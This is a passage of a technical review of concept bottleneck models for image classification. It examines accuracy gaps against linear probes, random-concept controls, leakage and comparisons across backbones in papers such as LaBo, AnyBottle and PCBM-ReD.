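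De Santis and colleagues object that the NEC restricts models with few classes too severely. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, even if the images within a class vary widely. A pineapple may be peeled or growing in a field, and a model may need different concepts for each. They propose counting the concepts that contribute to each decision instead. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score multiplied by its weight, and their measure is the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution. A class can then use many concepts, provided each image needs only a few.

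At a budget of five under this measure, the label-free model is 18.6 points behind the dense black box on CUB. De Santis and colleagues built a model from the black box's learned features, using GPT-4.1 to name the features and label images for them. Their model is 3.0 points behind at the same budget. Averaging over budgets from 5 to 30 reduces the label-free model's gap by 13 points, to 5.6, and theirs by half a point, to 2.5.

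*AnyBottle* plots the accuracy gap between the model and its black-box teacher against the total number of concepts in the model. It also reports how many concepts the model needs to reach 90% of its full accuracy, which is 27 or fewer on three of its datasets. Such a curve is more informative than accuracy at a single number of concepts, because readers can find the gap for as many concepts as they are willing to inspect.

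Zhao and colleagues reject the NEC because controlling it requires changes to training and extra tuning. This is true of reaching a chosen NEC, but anyone can count the nonzero weights of a finished linear layer. Their alternative, concept-efficient accuracy, divides accuracy by a penalty that grows with the total number of concepts m:

$$\text{CEA} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{(\log_b m)^{0.25}}$$

where b is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to tell the classes apart, or 8 for 200 species. The score makes a different trade-off visible, but it can hide large differences in accuracy. On CUB, the label-free model scores 45.7 and LaBo, another method that takes its concepts from a language model, scores 46.1, although LaBo is 8.2 points more accurate. The linear probe has no concepts and so gets no score at all, which leaves plain accuracy as the only way to calculate a gap with the black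 box.

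## High accuracy from meaningless concepts

Meaningless concepts other than random weights can also support an accurate model. Tapli and colleagues built linear models in the label-free family for ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using concepts such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio" from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. These models classified more than 85% of images correctly, as did models whose concepts were strings of random letters. A linear probe on the same ResNet-50 backbone gets 91.3%, so a paper could report a gap of about 6 points for a model whose explanations are meaningless.

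### Two linear layers make one

Let h be the d features that the backbone computes for an image. A linear concept layer multiplies them by a matrix W_c to get k concept scores, and a linear final layer multiplies those scores by W_f and adds a constant b for each class. The class scores are

$$W_f\,(W_c\,h) + b = (W_f W_c)\,h + b$$

The product W_f W_c has one row per class and one column per feature, like the weights of a linear probe, so every model of this form is a linear probe. The concept layer determines whether it can be the best one.

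Suppose the backbone has two features and the task is to tell crows from ravens. The best probe answers "crow" whenever 3h₁ − h₂ is positive. A bottleneck model has the concepts c₁ = h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₁ − h₂. If its final layer gives them weights of 1 and 2, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the bottleneck model is the probe. Here are four invented photographs:

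| Features (h₁, h₂) | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ + 2c₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 12 | Crow |
| (0, 4) | 4 | −4 | −4 | Raven |
| (2, 4) | 6 | −2 | 2 | Crow |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | Raven |

The concepts' names don't affect accuracy. Changing what the concepts measure need not affect it either, as long as the final layer can adapt. For example, if c₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ and c₂ = h₂, final-layer weights of 3 and −7 give the same probe, 3h₁ − h₂.

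The match fails if there are too few concepts. With only the original c₁, the first crow and the first raven both score 4, so no final layer can separate them. Adding a second concept that is always twice c₁ wouldn't help, because it adds no information. A strict sparsity limit can also prevent the match. If the final layer may use only c₂, the crows score 4 and −2 and the ravens −4 and −1, so no cut-off separates the crows from the ravens.

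The final layer can reproduce any probe on the d features if the concept layer's weight matrix, W_c, has rank d, which requires at least as many concepts as features. For a probe with weights V, the final layer's weights are then V multiplied by the pseudoinverse of W_c. If the rank is lower, the model can reproduce only probes whose rows are linear combinations of its concept vectors.

The label-free ImageNet model had over 4,500 concepts for 2,048 features, more than enough for a match. Its dense version still fell 2.0 points short of the black box. One likely reason is that many of its concepts are nearly the same. Copying the probe then takes very large weights that almost cancel, and training may not find them.

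With fewer concepts than features, even random concepts can come close. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for a concept layer whose weights are random draws from a normal distribution. If w holds a probe's weights for one class, the average squared error in imitating that class's score is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

and zero once k reaches d. Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With half as many random concepts as features, the bound is half of what it would be with hardly any.

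Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that far fewer random concepts may be enough. If the features of real images vary in only m directions, then m random concepts almost surely preserve all the information the probe uses. Real features probably lie near a curved surface, not a flat one, and the number of random concepts needed to preserve the distances between images then grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with d. This argument assumes that the surface has few dimensions, which may not hold for every network, and the final classifier may have to be non-linear to exploit that structure.

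### Random words and random weights

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, compared bird attributes written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five random English words. They used CLIP to score each photograph against each phrase and trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 phrases, the same as the number of dimensions in CLIP's image features, random words did as well as GPT-3's attributes, and halving the number reduced accuracy only slightly. With 64 phrases, the accuracy of random words dropped sharply.

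Yan and colleagues also tried phrases about wings in random colours, such as "red wings". In large numbers, these phrases did worse than random words because their scores overlap and add little to one another, but they did better in small numbers. The meaning of the concepts starts to matter when there are few of them. By searching for useful attributes, Yan and colleagues reached 60.3% accuracy on CUB with 32 attributes and 65.2% with 312.

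Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the concept layer with random numbers instead of using words, scaled each concept vector to length 1, and froze the layer. They then trained only a linear final layer with an elastic-net penalty. They did this for CUB with a ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with CLIP's ResNet-50, and for Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. For comparison, they trained post-hoc models, label-free models and VLG-CBM, which takes its concept labels from an object detector.

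The paper plots accuracies as curves instead of listing them. On all four datasets, accuracy rises towards that of the network without a bottleneck as the number of random concepts increases. The paper reports that models with real concepts were only marginally better than random layers of the same size. A decoder trained to rebuild the backbone's features from the random scores also made smaller errors as concepts were added, which supports the explanation that the final layer can recover the original features.

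Srivastava and colleagues included a random layer in their tables. This table uses their results to show each method's lead over that layer in percentage points, first with five concepts per class and then averaged over budgets from 5 to 30.

| Dataset and backbone | Label-free, 5 | Label-free, average | VLG-CBM, 5 | VLG-CBM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP ResNet-50 | 16.5 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 11.2 |
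| CIFAR-100, CLIP ResNet-50 | 27.0 | 15.0 | 36.2 | 19.3 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | −15.4 | −4.3 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 18.8 | 6.0 | 31.7 | 12.0 |

Most of these leads are substantial, so the learned concept layers contribute something when the final layer is sparse. The leads shrink as the budget grows, as expected from the algebra. The negative figures on CUB are partly unfair to the label-free method, because the random layer had 512 units, enough to preserve all 512 features, while the label-free model in its original study had only 211 concepts.

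A comparison with random weights can also fail to reveal a fault in the concept labels, because the random layer skips the labelling step. VLG-CBM's 6.9-point lead over the random layer on CUB is therefore not good evidence that its concepts matter. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza" and ran the detector as usual, the model came close to black-box accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. The detector again searched only for phrases on the correct species' list, so "bird pizza" became a label for a species.

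When the detector searched every photograph for every phrase, accuracy dropped for both real and random concepts, and the real ones were slightly ahead when each decision could use only a few concepts. De Santis and colleagues ran the same test on their model, which takes its concepts from the black box's learned features. They withheld the example images that normally accompany each concept, since those could have conveyed its original meaning. Real concepts did better with three to five concepts per decision, but random words did about as well with ten or more.

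### Does a non-linear layer help?

Tapli and colleagues attribute high accuracy with meaningless concepts to the linearity of the concept layer. They propose replacing the single linear layer with two, separated by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. They trained this encoder to reproduce the scores that SAIL, a vision-language model, gives each image for each concept. When they replaced GPT-3's concepts with random strings, the non-linear model's accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 points and varied more between runs, while the linear model's accuracy hardly changed.

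The non-linear model's accuracy fell from about 85% with real concepts to about 60% with random strings, which is good evidence that its accuracy depends on its concepts. But 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Part of the fall may come from the length of the lists, as there were 4,751 real concepts and only 2,500 random strings.

One reason for the remaining accuracy is that meaningless strings can have informative scores. SAIL turns a string such as "gsankm" into a vector and measures how closely its direction matches that of each image's vector. This score varies with the content of the image, and 2,500 such scores describe the image in some detail. An encoder that reproduces the scores well passes on the same information.

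The position of the ReLU also limits what it can do. The abstract places the non-linear layer between the concepts and the classifier, but the method places it inside the concept encoder. If the encoder's two layers have weights W₁ and W₂, the class scores are

$$W_f W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h) + b$$

so W_f and W₂ still combine into a single matrix. The model is a linear probe on the encoder's hidden layer instead of on the backbone. The choice of concepts affects what the hidden layer learns, which can explain the fall in accuracy, but the final layer can still use information that the concepts' names don't cover.

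Other results also suggest that a non-linearity is not enough to stop a model from gaining accuracy through meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to predict whether digits were odd or even from two irrelevant concepts. Its encoder had two hidden layers, ReLUs and a final sigmoid, but the network still reached 69% accuracy, where the true concept values allow only 50%. The recovery proof by Schmalwasser and colleagues also covers concept scores that pass through a reversible function such as tanh, provided the final classifier can undo it.

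A model doesn't strictly need a non-linearity to beat random weights, either. With five concepts per class on CIFAR-10, the label-free model has a linear concept layer and is still 16.5 points ahead of random weights.

### Recovering accuracy by distillation

The non-linear encoder is less accurate even with relevant concepts. To win back some of the loss, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. The teacher here is the linear probe. For a photograph of a husky, the label says only "husky", while the teacher might give 70% to husky and 25% to malamute, which tells the bottleneck model that the two look alike. The training loss for the final layer is

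$$\alpha\,(L_{\text{task}} + \text{elastic-net penalty}) + \beta\,T^2 D$$

where D measures how far the model's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Before comparing them, the method divides both models' raw scores by the temperature T, which evens out the probabilities and gives the less likely classes more influence. On ImageNet100, α and β were both 1 and T was 2.

| Model on ImageNet100 | Accuracy | Gap with the linear probe |
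|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.30% | |
| Linear bottleneck | 87.96% | 3.3 |
| Linear bottleneck, distilled | 90.37% | 0.9 |
| Non-linear bottleneck | 82.27% | 9.0 |
| Non-linear bottleneck, distilled | 85.56% | 5.7 |

Distillation closes a little over a third of the non-linear model's gap. On Places365 it closes less, raising accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the probe. The distilled linear model has the smallest gap on ImageNet100, at 0.9 points. Ranking models by the gap alone would therefore favor a design that worked almost as well with random letters.

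Distillation may also encourage the model to exploit leakage. It trains only the final layer, so it can't add information to the concept scores. But the teacher uses all the backbone's features, and copying its answers trains the final layer to use anything helpful in the scores, even information unrelated to the concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled models still need testing for leakage, even though the top concepts look highly relevant.

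### What the controls can prove

A model that gets 85% accuracy with random strings as concepts shows that 85% is possible without meaningful concepts, but not that a model with meaningful concepts works the same way. A linear bottleneck model computes every answer from its concept scores, and changing a score can change the answer, so Tapli and colleagues go too far in concluding that it ignores its concept layer. The algebra shows that, with enough concepts, the choice of concepts does little to restrict which classifier the model can learn.

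The Elements dataset comes with true concept labels, so it can be used to tell meaningful concepts from meaningless ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept layers on labels from several sources and tested each with two final layers. One was trained on the predicted concepts, as usual. The other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it works only if the concept scores represent the intended concepts. Guessing would give about 3% accuracy.

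| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained final layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO (used in VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With a trained final layer, all five models reach nearly perfect accuracy. The top two have sound concepts, but the one trained on Grounding DINO's labels is barely better than guessing under the correct rule. Random label mistakes did little harm because they averaged out in training. The mistakes of CLIP and Grounding DINO followed patterns in the image features, so the concept layer learned them. Grounding DINO would probably do better on photographs, because it learned from natural images and struggled to find geometric shapes on a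 white background.

Its 85% concept accuracy is no reassurance, presumably because most concepts are absent from any one image, and even truly accurate scores can leak.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves above a limit, which is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. Random strings describe nothing, so their limit on ImageNet100 is 1%, and about 84 of the linear model's 85 points are leakage. The measure is less useful for realistic concept lists. On CUB, the 112 concepts already identify every species, so the limit is 100% and no model can exceed it.

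### Which control to include

The most useful control to add to a comparison is the same model with meaningless concepts. Tapli and colleagues argue that comparing relevant with irrelevant concept sets should become standard practice. The control needs the same backbone, number of concepts, sparsity limit and tuning as the real model, and its random words should go through the same labelling process. Several random word lists would be better than one, since results with meaningless concepts can vary a good deal.

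Readers could then see both the model's accuracy gap with the black box and how much accuracy it loses when meaningless concepts replace its own. On ImageNet100, a different model does better on each measure. The linear model has the smaller gap but loses little accuracy with random strings, while the distilled non-linear model has a gap of 5.7 points and loses about 25 points.

If accuracy drops sharply when meaningless concepts replace the original ones, it depends on the choice of concepts, though each score may still not measure the concept it is named after. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the original concepts may also be meaningless, or the backbone may separate the classes so well that almost any set of scores would give similar accuracy, as on CUB with a ResNet-18 already trained on the same birds.

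Comparing two relevant concept lists can't show whether accuracy depends on the concepts being relevant. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write a new list of relevant concepts for ImageNet, accuracy was 71.89% instead of 71.95%, even though the concepts and weights behind individual predictions could differ considerably.

A low leakage score can't replace the control either. Skirzyński and colleagues found almost no leakage in a design called ECBM, because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

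Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and calculate the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when none do. With SAIL on ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, however, GPT-3's concepts and Roman law both averaged about 4.48, and on CUB Roman law scored better than the real bird attributes, at 4.42 against 4.46. The check may help to identify a bad concept list, but only with a suitable vision-language model.

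If a dataset has true concept labels, independent training is the closest equivalent to the correct rule on Elements. It would expose a concept layer whose scores are useful for the task but don't measure the concepts they are named after.

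## Comparisons across different image encoders

The image encoders used as backbones have improved quickly, so a new bottleneck model on a recent encoder will often beat an older model on an older one, whether or not it makes better use of concepts. Tapli and colleagues measured this effect in a grid of models, with a linear probe for every backbone. In the same paper, they also compared their most accurate models with figures from two earlier papers. That table has no linear probes and is much weaker evidence about the methods.

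### Sixteen models and four linear probes

Each model in the grid combines a backbone with a vision-language model, which supplies the concept scores for training. The backbones are a ResNet; DINOv2 and Franca, which were trained on unlabelled images; and Perception Encoder, which was trained mainly on images paired with text. All sixteen models appear to use the distilled non-linear design, since the entry for the ResNet and SAIL matches the 85.56% reported for that design.

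These are the accuracies on ImageNet100 in per cent, with the gap to the linear probe in brackets:

| Backbone | Linear probe | CLIP | SigLIP | FLAIR | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.30 | 89.16 (2.1) | 90.12 (1.2) | 87.00 (4.3) | 85.56 (5.7) |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 92.22 (0.5) | 91.74 (1.0) | 89.68 (3.0) | 89.28 (3.4) |
| Franca | 94.10 | 93.66 (0.4) | 93.68 (0.4) | 90.08 (4.0) | 88.40 (5.7) |
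| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 95.84 (0.7) | 96.14 (0.4) | 93.84 (2.7) | 93.56 (3.0) |

Concept bottleneck models are 0.4 to 2.1 points less accurate than a linear probe on the same encoder when the concept scores come from CLIP, and 3.0 to 5.7 points less accurate when they come from SAIL. Replacing the ResNet with Perception Encoder raises the accuracy of the CLIP-scored model by 6.7 points, which is more than any of these gaps. The least accurate concept bottleneck model on Perception Encoder is still 2.3 points more accurate than the ResNet's linear probe, though it is 3.0 points less accurate than Perception Encoder's linear probe.

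Tapli and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the vision-language model. This is true for accuracy, which changes by 6.0 to 8.0 points when only the backbone changes and by 2.6 to 5.3 when only the vision-language model does. But the vision-language model matters more for the gap to the probe. Changing it leaves the probe the same, so the gap also changes by 2.6 to 5.3 points, while changing the backbone changes the gap by only 0.8 to 2.7.

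A small gap in this grid doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts. CLIP and SigLIP give the smallest gaps but do poorly in the paper's entropy check for irrelevant concepts, while SAIL does well in that check but has the largest gaps. The researchers ran their random-string control only on models that used SAIL, so it is unknown whether the models with 0.4-point gaps would be just as accurate with meaningless concepts.

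Whether a better backbone reduces the accuracy lost to the bottleneck depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or relative to the black-box probe's error rate. With CLIP's scores, the gap shrinks from 2.1 points on the ResNet to 0.7 on Perception Encoder, but the probe's error rate also falls, from 8.7% to 3.4%. The bottleneck model therefore makes 25% more mistakes than the probe on the ResNet and 21% more on Perception Encoder, so the relative gap barely changes. With SAIL's scores, the gap in points nearly halves, while the excess of mistakes grows from 66% to 87%. Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as the black box approaches 100% accuracy, which is a ceiling effect.

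The smallest gaps also represent few test images. ImageNet100 normally has 5,000, so a gap of 0.42 points is 21 images. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the encoders. DINOv2 and Perception Encoder each come in several sizes, so the encoders being compared may differ in size as well as in pretraining.

### Three encoders behind one table

In their table of earlier methods, Tapli and colleagues compare their method, CBM-Suite, with the label-free model and LaBo. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues built LaBo on CLIP in *Language in a Bottle* (2022). GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second language model splits them into short phrases, and a selection algorithm keeps 50 phrases per class that are distinctive and cover different features. LaBo uses CLIP to score how well each phrase fits the image, without training a concept layer, and a linear final layer predicts the class from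 these scores.

The table gives three accuracies for CIFAR-100. The other papers supply the backbones and two of the three linear probes.

| Model | Accuracy in the table | Backbone | Linear probe on that backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM-Suite | 92.50% | Perception Encoder | not reported |
| LaBo | 86.82% | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.48% |
| Label-free | 65.13% | CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.10% |

ViT-L/14 is a vision transformer several times larger than the ResNet-50. LaBo's 86.82% is its accuracy on the images that Yang and colleagues used to choose settings. Its accuracy on the test images was 86.04%, which is the figure to compare with the probe's.

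LaBo's lead over the label-free model is then 20.9 points, and the two probes account for most of it:

$$\underbrace{86.0 - 65.1}_{20.9} = \underbrace{(87.5 - 70.1)}_{17.4} + \underbrace{(5.0 - 1.4)}_{3.5}$$

The last bracket is the difference between the two models' gaps, and the totals use unrounded figures. Yang and colleagues also ran LaBo on CLIP's ResNet-50, where it got 69.1%, 4.0 points more than the label-free model on the same encoder. By default, LaBo uses 5,000 concepts for CIFAR-100, while the label-free model uses 824. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 66.2% for LaBo on the ResNet-50 with 1,000 concepts. With similar encoders and numbers of concepts, LaBo's lead falls from about 21 points to about one.

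The same calculation is impossible for CBM-Suite's 92.50%, because the paper has no linear probe for Perception Encoder on CIFAR-100. If the probe beat CBM-Suite by about 0.7 points, as on ImageNet100 with CLIP's scores, it would get around 93%, and most of CBM-Suite's lead over LaBo would come from the encoder. That is only a guess, since the gap varies between datasets.

The table can be badly misleading on Places365. It puts CBM-Suite 11.0 points ahead of the label-free model, at 54.64% against 43.68%, but the closest thing to a matched comparison favors the label-free model. Elsewhere in the paper, Tapli and colleagues report CBM-Suite's accuracy on a ResNet-50, the architecture that the label-free model uses for this dataset, as 35.4%, which is 8.2 points below the label-free model. The two ResNet-50 probes are close, at 47.3% and 48.6%, so unequal features can't explain the reversal.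 Part of it probably comes from the concept scores, which were supplied by SAIL for the ResNet-50 model and by CLIP for the 54.64% model.

On ImageNet, CBM-Suite reaches 81.56%, 2.4 points below LaBo. Tapli and colleagues call this result competitive. A probe on LaBo's encoder reaches 83.90%. If a probe on CBM-Suite's encoder, Perception Encoder, is at least as accurate, CBM-Suite trails that probe by at least 2.3 points on ImageNet, more than three times its gap on ImageNet100.

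The table shows that someone free to choose the encoder can now get a concept bottleneck model with 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100. But it can't show that the non-linear concept layer or the distillation is responsible for that accuracy.

### The unexplained result on birds

For CUB, the table reports 86.73%, and the main text names a ResNet-18 as the backbone. This is 10.0 points above the 76.7% that Oikarinen and colleagues reported for a ResNet-18 black box on the same dataset, which was the higher of the two published baselines. A 10-point lead is hard to believe when the backbone has already been trained on these 200 species, even though a non-linear concept layer can in principle beat a linear classifier on the same features.

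The supplement suggests a simpler explanation for the 86.73% accuracy on CUB. It lists Perception Encoder with CLIP as the best pair for CUB and every other dataset except ImageNet100. That accuracy would be unsurprising with this backbone, since a linear probe on CLIP's ViT-L/14 already gets 84.5%. However, the supplement's list contradicts the paper's description of the CUB backbone as a ResNet-18, and the paper reports no linear probe on CUB that would show which is correct. A probe accuracy near 77% would suggest the usual ResNet-18, and one near 87% would suggest a much stronger backbone. The paper lists learning rates and distillation settings for CUB, but not the ResNet-18's source or its accuracy without concepts.

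LaBo's figure in the same column, 81.00%, is again its accuracy on the images used to choose settings. Its test accuracy is 81.90%. CUB's official split provides about thirty training photographs of each species, but Yang and colleagues held out ten to choose settings and trained on the other twenty. LaBo may therefore score somewhat higher than both figures when trained on all thirty.

Other papers have also compared bird models across encoders. *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) reports 80.02% accuracy on CUB, 5.7 points more than the label-free model. Semenov and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP's ViT-L/14, whereas the label-free model used a ResNet-18. If their CUB model also used the ViT-L/14, it was 1.9 points less accurate than LaBo on the same encoder and 4.5 points less accurate than Yang and colleagues' probe.

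### LaBo against a probe on its own encoder

Yang and colleagues made a much better comparison themselves, testing LaBo against a linear probe on the same CLIP encoder across eleven datasets, from common objects to skin lesions and satellite photographs. For some datasets they also used a smaller encoder, which separates the encoder's effect from LaBo's.

| Dataset | Encoder | LaBo | Linear probe | Gap |
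|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 87.9% | 88.8% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/14 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 70.1% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/14 | 86.0% | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| CUB | ViT-B/32 | 71.8% | 75.5% | 3.7 |
| CUB | ViT-L/14 | 81.9% | 84.5% | 2.6 |

The larger encoder raises LaBo's accuracy by 10 to 17 points but changes its gap with the black-box baseline by about a point at most, sometimes widening it and sometimes narrowing it.

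Averaged over the eleven datasets with all the training data, LaBo with ViT-L/14 gets 85.7% and the probe 87.4%, a gap of 1.7 points. The ceiling effect is strong here too. LaBo makes about 18% more mistakes than the probe on CIFAR-10 and 17% more on CUB, although the accuracy gaps are only 0.35 and 2.64 points. In its final layer, LaBo applies a softmax to each class's weights, which makes them positive and add up to 1. Without the softmax, average accuracy falls to 81.3% and the gap grows to 6.1 points.

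The paper also states that LaBo is on average 1.5 points more accurate than the probe. That average covers six amounts of training data:

| Images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 51.69% | 65.13% | 72.33% | 77.38% | 81.53% | 87.38% |
| LaBo | 63.35% | 68.10% | 72.08% | 76.19% | 79.11% | 85.72% |
| Gap | −11.66 | −2.97 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 2.42 | 1.66 |

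LaBo's average lead depends on the first column. Without it, the probe is ahead by 0.5 points.

LaBo's 11.7-point lead with one image per class comes from unequal supervision. LaBo starts with GPT-3's descriptions of each class, while the probe has to learn each class from a single image. A black box can use text as well. CLIP can classify an image without any further training by choosing the class name that fits it best. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports that this method averages 69.7% on the same eleven datasets, which is better than LaBo with one or two images per class. LaBo is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it removes class names from its concepts, but classifying by class name is still a relevant option for a user with very few images.

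### A gap of 0.41 points

Gong and colleagues tested their method, PCBM-ReD, on the same eleven datasets. It averages 86.97% accuracy, 0.41 points below the linear probe and 1.25 points above LaBo.

The method starts from patterns in the encoder's features and uses language models to describe them in short phrases. It then keeps the phrases whose CLIP text vectors are best at rebuilding the image vectors. If h is an image's vector and t_j the text vector of concept j, the method finds concept scores w_j such that

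$$h \approx \sum_j w_j\, t_j$$

It discards whatever the sum fails to rebuild and trains a linear layer on the sum. With weights V and constants b, the class scores are

$$V \sum_j w_j\, t_j + b = \sum_j w_j\,(V t_j) + b$$

so each concept contributes its score times a fixed weight for each class, as in any concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer.

The number of concepts helps explain the small gap. PCBM-ReD gives at least 650 concepts a nonzero score for every image, and the ViT-L/14's image vectors have 768 entries. With that many independent concepts, their weighted sum can come very close to the original vector, and a linear layer on the sum is then nearly a linear probe. Gong and colleagues' results support this. When they used CLIP to classify images by class name from the rebuilt vectors instead of the originals, accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less on every dataset.

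The gap therefore mainly shows that the method copies the encoder's vectors well, and is weaker evidence that a few readable concepts are enough for accurate classification. In the method's favour, average accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets and CUB nearly levels off at 300 concepts, and 39 volunteers generally rated its explanations above LaBo's. But the volunteers saw only the top few of at least 650 concepts.

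The baseline also has weaknesses. Gong and colleagues copied the probe's accuracies from Yang and colleagues, who had trained it on CLIP's features from before the final projection into the space that images and text share. LaBo and PCBM-ReD both use the vectors after that projection, so the gaps between their accuracies and the probe's include the effect of any information lost in the projection. The encoder's weights may differ as well. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's release of CLIP, while Gong and colleagues used a ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP without specifying which weights, and that collection includes both OpenAI's and others trained on different data.

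PCBM-ReD beats the copied probe on ImageNet by 0.58 points, or about 290 of 50,000 images. This gap is too large to be sampling error, which suggests either that the weights differed or that the probe was not the best linear classifier available. Almost all of the average gap across datasets comes from the datasets of aircraft, skin lesions and satellite photographs. On the other eight datasets, the gains and losses cancel out.

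*V2C-CBM* (2025) allows a check on the copied figures because it reports results for a ViT-L/14 probe trained three times on ten of the datasets. Nine of its averages are within 0.3 points of Yang and colleagues' results. The exception is the satellite photographs, where it reports 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and they report 95.0%. PCBM-ReD gets 93.3% on that dataset, so it is 1.7 points behind Yang and colleagues' probe and 0.6 behind the one in *V2C-CBM*. The paper also shows that bottleneck methods can perform similarly on a shared encoder, with three earlier methods, including LaBo, scoring between 86.0% and 86.4% on CIFAR-100.

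### Measuring each model against its own teacher

In October 2026, *AnyBottle* proposed a fairer way to compare methods when each has its own backbone. For each method, the researchers trained a black-box teacher on that method's frozen features and reported how far the bottleneck model fell short of the teacher. Every teacher was a small network with one hidden layer, and all methods used the same data splits and three random seeds. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

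The accuracy gap between a concept bottleneck model and a black-box network on the same backbone measures the effect of the bottleneck without including differences between backbones. If Tapli and colleagues' table had included these gaps, readers could not have mistaken a better encoder for a better method. AnyBottle's gaps range from −1.1 points on flowers to 2.2 on skin lesions and average 0.4 over six image datasets.

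But the choice of teacher can also make a gap small. UCBM, one of the rival methods, uses a ResNet-50 teacher trained on ImageNet, and four of the six datasets are subsets of ImageNet. The researchers acknowledge that UCBM's gaps are small on those four because its teacher's accuracy is close to the maximum.

A weak teacher makes the bottleneck look even better by comparison. In one experiment, the teacher was a small language model that classified sentences in medical abstracts by role, such as "methods" or "results", without any training on the task.

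| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | Balanced accuracy | Gap with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 27.9% | |
| AnyBottle, about 23 concepts | 43.8% | −15.9 |
| Linear probe on all candidate concepts | 70.9% | −43.0 |

Guessing among the five roles would give 20% accuracy. AnyBottle beats its teacher by almost 16 points but is 27 points below a linear probe on the pool from which it chose its concepts. On news topics, it beats the untrained teacher by 0.8 points and trails the probe by 17.8. The researchers acknowledge that a poor teacher limits what their selection can achieve. They also report that the gaps between methods narrow on skin lesions, the image dataset with the weakest teacher.

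AnyBottle's gap also partly reflects its stopping rule. The method adds concepts one at a time and can stop once the model is within 0.1 points of the teacher on the validation images. Because it is designed to reach a small validation gap, the number of concepts it needed is more informative than the gap itself. The test gap is still a fair check. On ten dog breeds, the model matched its teacher on the validation images but fell 1.8 points short on the test images.

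Before choosing concepts, the researchers also fine-tuned the concept pool on each dataset so that it preserved the teacher's predictions. On skin lesions, this cut the gap to the teacher from 12.4 points to 2.2. DN-CBM also draws its concepts from a pool learned without labels, but it used its pool as released. Some of AnyBottle's advantage over DN-CBM may therefore come from the fine-tuning, and the gap to the teacher doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the choice of concepts.

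Even with strong teachers and equal preparation, the accuracy gap would also depend on the backbone. In Tapli and colleagues' grid, the same method with SAIL's scores loses 5.7 points on Franca and 3.0 on Perception Encoder. Two methods with gaps of 3 and 5 points on different backbones could therefore rank in the opposite order on a shared one.

*AnyBottle* states that absolute accuracies aren't comparable across the methods it evaluates, because a higher accuracy may only reflect a better backbone. Users still need absolute accuracies to choose a model, so a paper should report the teacher's accuracy alongside the gap between the teacher and the concept bottleneck model.

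Sharing a backbone avoids most of these problems. In *AnyBottle*'s comparison, the label-free model and DN-CBM use the same CLIP weights, so readers can compare those two directly. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) trains its method twice on each dataset. The first run uses the backbone from earlier papers on that dataset and an earlier paper's concept lists, which allows comparison with older results. The second uses CLIP's ViT-B/16, for comparison with models built on newer encoders. The two runs take little compute when the backbone is frozen.

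## Whether the black box was tuned as hard as the bottleneck

Researchers try several learning rates and other settings for each model and keep the best, and the reported accuracy tends to rise with the number of settings tried. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when both models share a backbone, concept labels and test images. A team that spends weeks tuning its own bottleneck model and an afternoon tuning the black box will probably understate the accuracy gap between them, even if it reports every result accurately.

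### What extra trials are worth

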